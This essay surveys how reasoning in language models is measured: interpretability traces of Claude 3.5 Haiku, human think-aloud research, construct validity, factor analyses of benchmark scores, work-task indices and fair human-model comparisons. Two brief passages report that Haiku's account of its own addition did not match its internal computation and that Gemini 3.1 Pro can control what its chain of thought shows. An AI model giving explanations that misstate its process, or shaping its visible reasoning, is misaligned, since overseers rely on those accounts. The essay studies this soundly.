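Language models write one token at a time, so a model could write most of a line before choosing a final word that rhymes and makes sense. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to do this when they gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

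The researchers also inserted words the model had not chosen. One poem began with the moon casting its "gentle light", and without intervention Haiku ended the second line with "night". When the researchers activated features for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They inserted either "green" or "rabbit" in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the rabbit poem, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any other point in the line, which is strong evidence that the features at the line break were guiding what followed.

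The model planned in the sense that it selected an end point and chose earlier words to reach it. This is far simpler than solving a Blocksworld task, which requires tracking how each action changes the situation. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the others, or the method may have missed the plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares other language models and describes similar planning circuits.

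### How much of the process the method covers

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those they explained only a small fraction of what happened in the network. The imitation network doesn't show how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, and it doesn't capture some of the model's activity. Each trace covers the choice of a single token, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

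The method can still show that a plausible explanation is false. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. A step grader would approve that explanation, but it doesn't match the internal activity the researchers observed. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

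### What people report about their own thinking

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out when spoken reports are good evidence of thinking in 1980 and again in their 1984 book *Protocol Analysis*. In a think-aloud study, participants say what is on their minds while they work, without trying to explain it. In one classic puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. A participant might say early on that T must be 0, because 5 + 5 = 10. Researchers can compare the order of such remarks with the order a theory of problem-solving predicts.

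Ericsson and Simon argued that saying their thoughts aloud while solving a problem may slow people down but does not otherwise change how they solve it. Asking people to explain their choices can change how they solve it, because they may consider things they would otherwise have ignored. Reports given afterwards are less reliable, since people may forget what they were thinking or fill in the gaps.

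Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence against self-reports in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

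They also discussed a 1931 study by Norman Maier that closely resembles a hint experiment. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Many people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum, but even when questioned, fewer than a third acknowledged the hint.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general ideas about why someone would act that way. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only read about a situation tended to suggest the same reasons as the participants. Haiku's account of how it added fits this description well. Ericsson and Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson's examples mostly concerned influences people had never noticed, or questions asked too late, so the failures didn't discredit reports people make during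 a task of their conscious thoughts.

A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud than to a later explanation, because the model writes it before answering. But the model also uses it as scratch paper, reading the text as it continues, and developers may have shaped it through training, so Ericsson and Simon's conditions don't automatically apply to models. The human studies do show that people can reason even when they fail to acknowledge a hint. Maier's participants still had to work out how to use a swinging cord, even if they didn't know where the idea came from.

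### Using process evidence with a score

Evidence of how a model reached its answers can change how we interpret its score. For example, the rules models wrote for ConceptARC puzzles showed that some of their correct grids came from unintended patterns. What a chain of thought contains is generally better evidence than what it leaves out. Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour names in its chain of thought, for instance, was strong evidence that it knew the puzzles.

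In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro never named four of the disguised planning domains. It could have recognized them without writing this down, which would weaken the comparison between recognized and unrecognized domains. Cheng notes that this model is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which is another reason to treat the comparison with caution.

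Evidence that a model uses a process doesn't show how often the model uses it. The Dallas experiment explains one answer in detail, but it doesn't show how many of the correct answers on a benchmark involve an intermediate step. To estimate that number, researchers would have to examine a representative sample of the questions, including those on which the method fails.

Measurements also cannot settle what should count as reasoning. In the Dallas example, Haiku used an intermediate step, Texas, at the same time as a shortcut that also favoured "Austin". Someone who defines reasoning as combining facts to reach a conclusion could point to the Texas step. Others could accept the same measurements but disagree because they require the conclusion to depend only on logical steps.

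## From test scores to a claim about a capacity

The statement "this system can reason" goes further than any test result because it implies that the system will also solve problems nobody has given it, including kinds that the test left out. To justify the statement, researchers need evidence that the test measures reasoning (construct validity). Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what that evidence should be. Freiesleben compares three accounts and asks which suits language models.

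### Three accounts of validity

The oldest account comes from the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. A test is valid if its scores relate to other measurements as the network predicts.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The questionnaire might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If its scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety is the better explanation, because ambitious students should differ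 from others in their career aims.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. Each conclusion needs an argument, and each step of the argument needs support. For example, a company might choose a model to check tax returns because the model scored well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The company would have to argue that the scoring is accurate, that the problems are a fair sample of school mathematics, and that skill at school mathematics carries over to tax returns, which is the weakest of the three steps.

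The third account is the simplest. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

### Choosing an account for language models

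Freiesleben prefers the network account to the causal one, which requires reasoning to exist inside a model as an attribute. It is unclear what that would mean beyond the model behaving in certain ways. Researchers who look inside models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as representing a particular place or doing addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben considers it too restrictive to reserve words like "reasoning" for people, because such words help people describe and predict what models do.

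Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion from a score but offer little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Kane accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network. The network account is also more practical for language models than for humans, since researchers can easily give the same model dozens of extra tests, which few human volunteers would tolerate. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

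The best argument for the causal account is that scores can correlate as expected for the wrong reason. Suppose we expect reasoning to correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and the answers to tests of both have leaked onto the web. The models that memorized the most answers would do best on both kinds of test, so the expected correlation would appear, but recall would have caused it. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and replies that if a causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so checking for them is at least a necessary step.

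The argument-based account is strongest when one score has several uses. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school math, but want more justification for using it to measure logical reasoning. Calling the test simply valid or invalid would obscure this difference. American professional standards for educational and psychological testing have also treated validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used.

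Freiesleben acknowledges that the three accounts can be combined. A network can specify what "reasoning" means, an argument can justify a particular use of the score, and causal evidence can rule out other explanations for the score, such as leaked answers.

Results that contradict the network are harder to handle. If a model does very well on reasoning tests and badly on working memory tests, either a test is faulty or a theory of human abilities doesn't fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but researchers who always blamed the test could never discover that abilities are organized differently in models than in people.

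### Four kinds of evidence

Whichever account they favour, researchers look for much the same kinds of evidence:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example for a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks represent everything the construct covers | It includes induction as well as syllogisms |
| Convergent | Scores correlate with other tests of the same construct | Models that do well also do well on another reasoning test |
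| Discriminant | Scores correlate less with tests of different constructs | The correlation with a history quiz is lower |
| Criterion | Scores correlate with an outcome outside the test | Models that do well also make fewer mistakes in office work |

Benchmark designers often provide little of this evidence. Bean and colleagues selected 445 benchmarks from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, using a keyword search, screening by GPT-4o mini and a manual check. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5%. Only about 41% of the 445 benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of what they measured.

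The evidence on content was also thin. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from whatever datasets were easy to obtain. Only 35% of the papers compared their results with those of a similar benchmark, which is the first step towards convergent evidence. Few papers tested their comparisons statistically, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, and those may be better or worse.

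Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, check for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the link between the test and the claim. For GSM8K, they suggest letting a model answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. A model could then answer the pencil problem with "5 × 12 − 17", and an arithmetic mistake would no longer count as a failure of reasoning. They also suggest rating how much reading comprehension and how much logic each problem requires.

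### The factor model

Researchers usually study convergent and discriminant validity with a factor model, which explains scores on many tests by a few abilities that nobody can observe directly:

x = Λη + ε

Here x is a list of one subject's test scores and η (eta) is a list of that subject's abilities. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each ability. The last term, ε (epsilon), covers everything specific to a single test, such as a confusing instruction or bad luck. Researchers observe only x and estimate the rest from how test scores correlate across many subjects.

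An invented example shows how this works. Suppose there are two reasoning tests (syllogisms and number series) and two knowledge tests (history and biology). All scores and abilities are standardized, meaning that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own ability and 0 on the other, so that, for example:

syllogisms = 0.8 × reasoning + 0 × knowledge + ε₁

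history = 0 × reasoning + 0.8 × knowledge + ε₃

Suppose also that reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.5, and that the ε terms are unrelated to the abilities and to each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings and the correlation between the abilities behind them. This gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the two reasoning tests and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 for syllogisms and history.

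| Illustrative correlations | Syllogisms | Number series | History | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number series | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| History | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Biology | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

The correlations of 0.64 are convergent evidence, and the lower ones are discriminant evidence. If reasoning and knowledge correlated at 0.95 instead of 0.5, the lower correlations would rise to 0.61, and researchers would have little reason to treat them as two abilities.

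### Reasoning and knowledge in real scores

Real scores look more like that second case. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another.

Desai and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers, assuming either that two benchmarks measured one shared ability or that each measured a separate one. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The assumption of separate abilities raised the score by an average of 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning, and by 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. Two reasoning benchmarks were therefore no more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

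The format of a benchmark also affected the rankings. The researchers compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), which used multiple choice, exact matching or grading by a language model. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. In the factor model, this means tests with the same format have related ε terms, so two tests can correlate without measuring the same ability. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between two multiple-choice tests as proof that both measure reasoning.

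Some benchmarks appear to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

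### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this tendency with a general factor called *g*. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer also found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

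A single component can account for much of the variation even when there are several abilities, so these figures don't establish that models have one general ability, such as reasoning. The example in the invented table above has two separate abilities, but the largest component still accounts for (1 + 0.64 + 0.32 + 0.32) / 4 = 57% of the variation.

Scores can also rise together because something else affects all of them. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones would do better at arithmetic and know more words, because older children are taller and have had more schooling. Similarly, newer language models are often larger and have usually had more or better training. Krakauer allowed for this by subtracting the average improvement over time from the scores on each benchmark. The main component then accounted for 77% of the variation instead of 90%. Release date therefore explains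 part of the pattern, but models from the same month can still differ greatly in size and training.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers build specialized reasoning models. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so the drop is weak evidence of a trend.

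Model size and training data may also affect different skills. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mathematical skill was more closely linked to the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning to model size. A general factor could combine these effects simply because developers tend to increase model size and training data together.

The general factor may still be real. Older children are better at arithmetic partly because of their age, but the difference in ability is real. If greater size gives a model a broader ability to reason, subtracting the effect of size would remove part of what researchers want to measure.

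### Separating size from ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, includes size in the factor model instead of subtracting it. The data are the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The "structured capabilities model" adds a second equation, which can be written as

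η = w ln(n) + ζ

where n is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. The weights w state how much each ability increases with size, and ζ (zeta) is the part of a model's ability that its size doesn't predict. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability.

Kearns also replaced the usual straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because average scores should not fall below the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%. If guessing would score 0%, going from 90% to 95% on this curve takes about as much extra ability as going from 50% to 68%.

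The table shows how much of the variation that the tasks share is due to each of the largest factors.

| Version of the model | Largest factor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% | 16% | not given |
| S-curve, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| S-curve, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first row was mostly a stand-in for size. The second row weakens this explanation, because the factor broke up in almost the same way when the model did not include size. The S-curve seems to explain most of the change. Adding size improved the two measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity, but other measures of fit became slightly worse.

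The first of the three factors in the full model mainly involves simple counting and reading tables, the second includes both logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third involves keeping track of a situation over several steps. Reasoning tasks are thus spread over more than one factor, and the factors don't correspond to reasoning and knowledge. Kearns interpreted them this way after seeing the results and doesn't claim that the factors cause the scores.

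Kearns also left out one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the best fifth of the scores on the missing task. The new model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that doesn't allow for measurement error and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. It beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error comes from a single task, on which both methods predicted poorly.

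The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because many models on the public leaderboard that Kearns used are near-duplicates. In a similar 2024 analysis, Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models from the leaderboard to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns's approach is still an advance in one respect, because it makes the influence of model size an explicit assumption that other researchers can test.

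### Differences between models and processes within one

A factor describes how subjects differ, which may reveal little about what happens inside any of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) illustrates this with a question that 70% of people at a certain level of intelligence answer correctly. Each of these people might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the other 30% never. A single round of testing would give the same result either way.

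Psychologists can't measure how reliably a person answers a question by asking it repeatedly, because people remember the question. Researchers can do this with a language model, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Repeated attempts would show how reliable that model is, but not how it reaches its answers.

Factor analysis can also miss an ability that all the subjects share. If every car in a race had the same engine, the engine would explain none of the differences in speed, even though it moves every car. Likewise, if all models were equally good at some basic step of reasoning, no factor for it would appear. Even when a factor does appear, the models may get their scores in different ways. To find out what happens inside one model, researchers need evidence from that model, such as the experiment in which changing the Texas features changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer.

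### Reasoning scores and practical work

The most important question for an employer is usually whether models that score well on reasoning tests also do useful work, which is a question of criterion validity. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index because it was unclear how progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning translated into economic value. The index consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with that of a paid professional. The main score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is judged at least as good.

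The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models also had better harnesses, so the increase isn't due to the models alone. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

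A model can score high on a reasoning test and still succeed less often at work. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 98.5% of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but completed fewer than half of the freelance projects. The projects also require skills that reasoning tests don't measure, such as judging whether an animation looks right, so a failed project doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned poorly.

Reasoning scores could still predict which models do better at work, just as an entrance exam can identify the strongest students even if most of them later struggle. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on the index and tied at 78% on the reasoning questions in HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. These results fit the idea, but two models are too few to establish a correlation.

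Even a strong correlation across many models would be hard to interpret, because newer models tend to be better at everything. A more informative study would compare models released at about the same time and test whether adding their reasoning scores improves predictions based on their knowledge scores. If it didn't, an employer would learn nothing extra from the reasoning test.

The index is only a sample of practical work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us*, expect progress on it and two similar benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelance architect, for instance, also has to work out what a client wants and deal with changes after the plans are finished.

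## Giving humans and models the same test

Researchers often describe a model's reasoning by comparing it with people's, for example by saying that the model solves more puzzles than the average person or makes a mistake that most children would avoid. Such a comparison needs human results from the same test, under conditions that don't favour either side, because even a small difference in the test or the conditions can change which side does better.

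### Nested sentences

In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses. In "The dogs that the girl who the teachers know feeds are hungry", for example, "are" has to agree with "dogs", although "girl" and "teachers" come between them. People did better than the models on the difficult sentences, which suggested that the models hadn't fully mastered the grammar.

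But as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the people received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models received no examples or explanation of the task. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

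The examples may have taught the models the pattern they needed, but the training given to people could have taught them the same pattern, and a handful of examples can't replace a knowledge of grammar. Lampinen's result shows that the earlier comparison was poor evidence that models handle nested clauses worse than people do. It doesn't show that models process those clauses in the same way as people.

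### Conditions that have to match

Practice is only one of the conditions that can differ:

| Condition | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Instructions | People can ask what a question means, but the model can't |
| Practice | People get warm-up problems with feedback, and the model gets none |
| Format | People see pictures, and the model reads digits |
| Time | People can think for as long as they like, but the model must answer at once |
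| Tools | The model can run code, but people can't use a calculator |
| Memory | The model can refer back to the whole text, but people hear it once |
| Attempts | The model's best answer out of five competes with a person's only answer |
| Motivation | People earn the same amount however carelessly they answer |

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving humans and models the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. The rule is clear and suits a buyer who wants to know whether a person or a model does better under certain working conditions. But identical conditions can be harder for one side. Counting through a shuffled alphabet was far harder for GPT-4 than for people, and the models that solved ConceptARC's grids when they were presented as text failed nearly all of them when they were presented as images.

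A required answer format can have a similar effect. In *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test in which solvers infer a rule from examples, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model scored 0%. The researchers put all the model's failures in a category that covers both badly formatted answers and breakdowns in reasoning. On another benchmark, the same model used the required format only 29% of the time before extra training and 100% afterwards. The 0% score on *A2RBench* may therefore be a poor measure of the model's ability to infer rules.

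### Infants, chimpanzees and machines

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to work around such obstacles, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that AI researchers should borrow their methods. For example, babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at an object resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. They may drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands well, rather than because they don't know that things fall.

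Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. This made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language, not just the vocal tract for it.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a picture of a cat for a dog. When researchers designed changes to fool programs that viewed pictures through a simulated retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.

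Researchers can also test people under the same limitation as a machine. Some programs have to pick a label from a fixed list, even for a meaningless pattern, which they might label "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

The third approach is to give humans and models different tasks that serve the same purpose, much as experimenters motivate rats with water and human adults with money. This approach requires the most judgement, because a tester who adapts a task too generously may remove the difficulty it was meant to measure. In a grammar test, a tester can safely hint at how to answer, but a hint about which word the verb agrees with would remove that difficulty.

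One difference that survived these checks was in judging whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, but nine image-recognition networks did no better than chance, or barely better. The researchers suggested that networks without feedback, which process an image in one direction only, are fundamentally unable to learn such relations well. However, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a case study of visual reasoning to argue that feedback may not be necessary. A fair test can therefore establish a real difference between people and particular machines without showing that all machines of that type share it.

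### Bias against models and in their favour

Millière and Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to language models. They use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging models by human standards without justifying those standards. One form is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something unrelated to that ability may have caused the failure.

In one example, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. Answering a question about grammar requires more than being sensitive to grammar. Nobody can read such probabilities from a person, so this method doesn't treat models and humans identically, but researchers also test babies differently from adults, by measuring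 how long they stare.

Something inside a network can also keep it from using what it has learned. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Even after a network had learned a general method, answers it had memorized earlier could interfere, and its accuracy on new sums improved only once those memories faded. Its behaviour alone would not have shown that it had already learned the method.

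Another form of the bias is to dismiss a model's success because it used a different method from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum, which is not how schools teach addition. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether such a method works for new sums. An unusual method could pass that test if it were general, unlike a memorized table of answers.

One objection is that humans are the natural standard because they are the only clear example of reasoning in language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they don't think every feature of those abilities should be a requirement. If running on a brain were part of the definition of reasoning, no experiment could show that a computer reasons.

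The opposite error is to assume that humanlike answers come from humanlike abilities. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* compares this to seeing a robot smile and unconsciously assuming that it is happy. Exams designed for people make this error easy to commit because they don't test abilities that nearly every candidate has. For example, a medical exam doesn't check whether the candidate will remember a patient's name five minutes later.

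Critics can also compare models with an idealized human. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", a term coined by the philosopher Cameron Buckner. For example, a critic who cites one illogical answer as proof that a model can't reason may be imagining a person who never answers illogically. Testing actual people is the best protection against this error.

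### Which humans

Only about a third of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. When benchmark designers do include people, the result depends heavily on whom they choose.

*A2RBench* shows how much the choice can matter. Its tasks use sequences, grids and three-dimensional cubes of symbols. In one, "CAT" becomes "LiHCa" because C, A and T are the 3rd, 1st and 20th letters of the alphabet, and Li, H and Ca are the symbols for the 3rd, 1st and 20th elements. Fifteen people attempted the same 108 tasks with no time limit. The table shows the percentage each group got right.

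| Solver | All tasks | Sequences | Grids | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five computer science PhD participants | 68.5% | 94.4% | 88.3% | 22.8% |
| Five computer science undergraduates | 48.3% | 88.9% | 46.1% | 10.0% |
| Five other undergraduates | 25.2% | 61.7% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.8% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 36.1% |

In their summary, Ma and colleagues compare the best model's score of 39.8% with a human score of 68.5%, which is the score of the PhD group alone. All fifteen people averaged 47.3%, and the undergraduates from other subjects did much worse than the model. The appendix does describe the results as a baseline for separate groups, not as a single human level.

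The results for cubes are also inconsistent. In the breakdown by group, the PhD participants scored 22.8%, below Gemini 3 Pro's 36.1%, but another table in the same appendix lists "human" accuracy as 69.4%. Both tables give 68.5% as the overall human score, so that figure may be right, but it's unclear whether the model did better or worse than the PhD group on cubes.

Memory can also give people an advantage. The 108 tasks include 36 that appear twice, once with their original symbols and once with different ones. A person who worked out the rule the first time may recognize it the second time. A model that starts each task afresh, as is usual, can't benefit in this way.

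Which people to test depends on the claim. Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI with human abilities in general, so they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education or its equivalent. For a claim about professional work, professionals make more sense. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used skilled programmers and other specialists with an average of about five years' experience. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at short tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from two collections of mostly longer tasks, so even experts' success rate may be far below 100%.

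### The average, the best and the panel

Researchers also have to decide how to combine people's results. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Their average score will be 70%, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time, and at least one of them will be right 97% of the time. Any of these figures could appear in a report as "human performance". The same calculation applies to three attempts by one model, so comparing a model's single attempt with the best of several people's attempts favours the people.

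*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, uses the best human attempt on each task as its human baseline. At least two experts tried each task, after the researchers had paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. This demanding standard is sensible for judging whether AI can match a well-prepared specialist, but it would overstate how well a typical specialist performs.

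In some tests, people also have AI help. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task and could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant. On most tasks, the better of the two scored higher than an automated agent using the same model. This comparison shows what a person adds to the model, but it doesn't show how well people do without AI. It may understate the human advantage, because the agent's score was the average of three successful attempts and left out failures.

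Readers can judge such choices only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also asks what resources participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who have no human results are asked to explain why.

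### When people disagree with the answer key

People's answers can also reveal problems with a test. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 online workers questions from nine benchmarks of social understanding, moral judgement and similar abilities. On average, their answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On questions about whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the official label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

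A model that scored 100% on such a test would be unlike most people. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish *human-level* performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from *human-like* performance, which also means making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. They chose subjective topics, and their criticism applies much less to a syllogism, where the answer key can be right even if most people disagree with it.

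ConceptARC shows that models and people can score similarly on a reasoning test but describe its rules differently. o3's accuracy on text grids was slightly higher than people's on images. But Beger and colleagues found that people's written rules more often used words such as "object" or "square", while models' rules more often used words such as "row", "cell" or "value". The different formats may explain some of this, because a picture draws attention to shapes and a table of digits draws attention to rows.

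### Equal ability, unequal chances

Even with well-chosen participants and matching conditions, a question can be harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Psychologists study this with item response models, which relate a subject's ability to the chance of answering a particular question, or item, correctly. A common version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When θ equals b, P is 50%. The value a, called discrimination, determines how sharply P rises with ability.

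Measurement invariance means that subjects of equal ability have the same chance on each item, whatever group they belong to:

P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

Suppose a person and a model both have average ability (θ = 0), and a = 1. Counting the letters in a word might have a difficulty of −1 for people, who can see the letters, and 1 for models, which may receive the word in pieces longer than a letter. The person's chance of answering correctly is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, and the model's is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%. A test of such items would show a gap of 46 percentage points between two subjects of equal ability.

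The total score can also hide the problem. If half the items favoured people by this much and the other half favoured models by the same amount, people and models would both average 50%. The test would look fair even though every item was unfair, and a designer could make either side score higher by changing the mix of items.

Detecting unfair items is difficult because the formula depends only on the difference between θ and b. The same 73% and 27% would result if the item had a difficulty of 0 for both groups but the person's ability were 1 and the model's were −1. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need some items they have good reason to think are equally difficult for both groups. For two groups of students, they might use questions on material both schools taught the same way, but it is much less obvious which questions are equally difficult for a person and a neural network.

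### Tests of invariance between people and models

Researchers can reject invariance in its strong form if they estimate the item parameters separately for people and models and find significant differences. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) uses a personality test to explain this procedure. When invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in people and models, if models have it at all.

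Dorner and colleagues found such failures in 2023 when they gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted some scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers didn't group into the five traits, such as extraversion, that the questionnaire measures in people. Yet the models sometimes had acceptable scores on a common measure of whether answers are consistent with one another, so a researcher who checked only that measure could have missed the problem.

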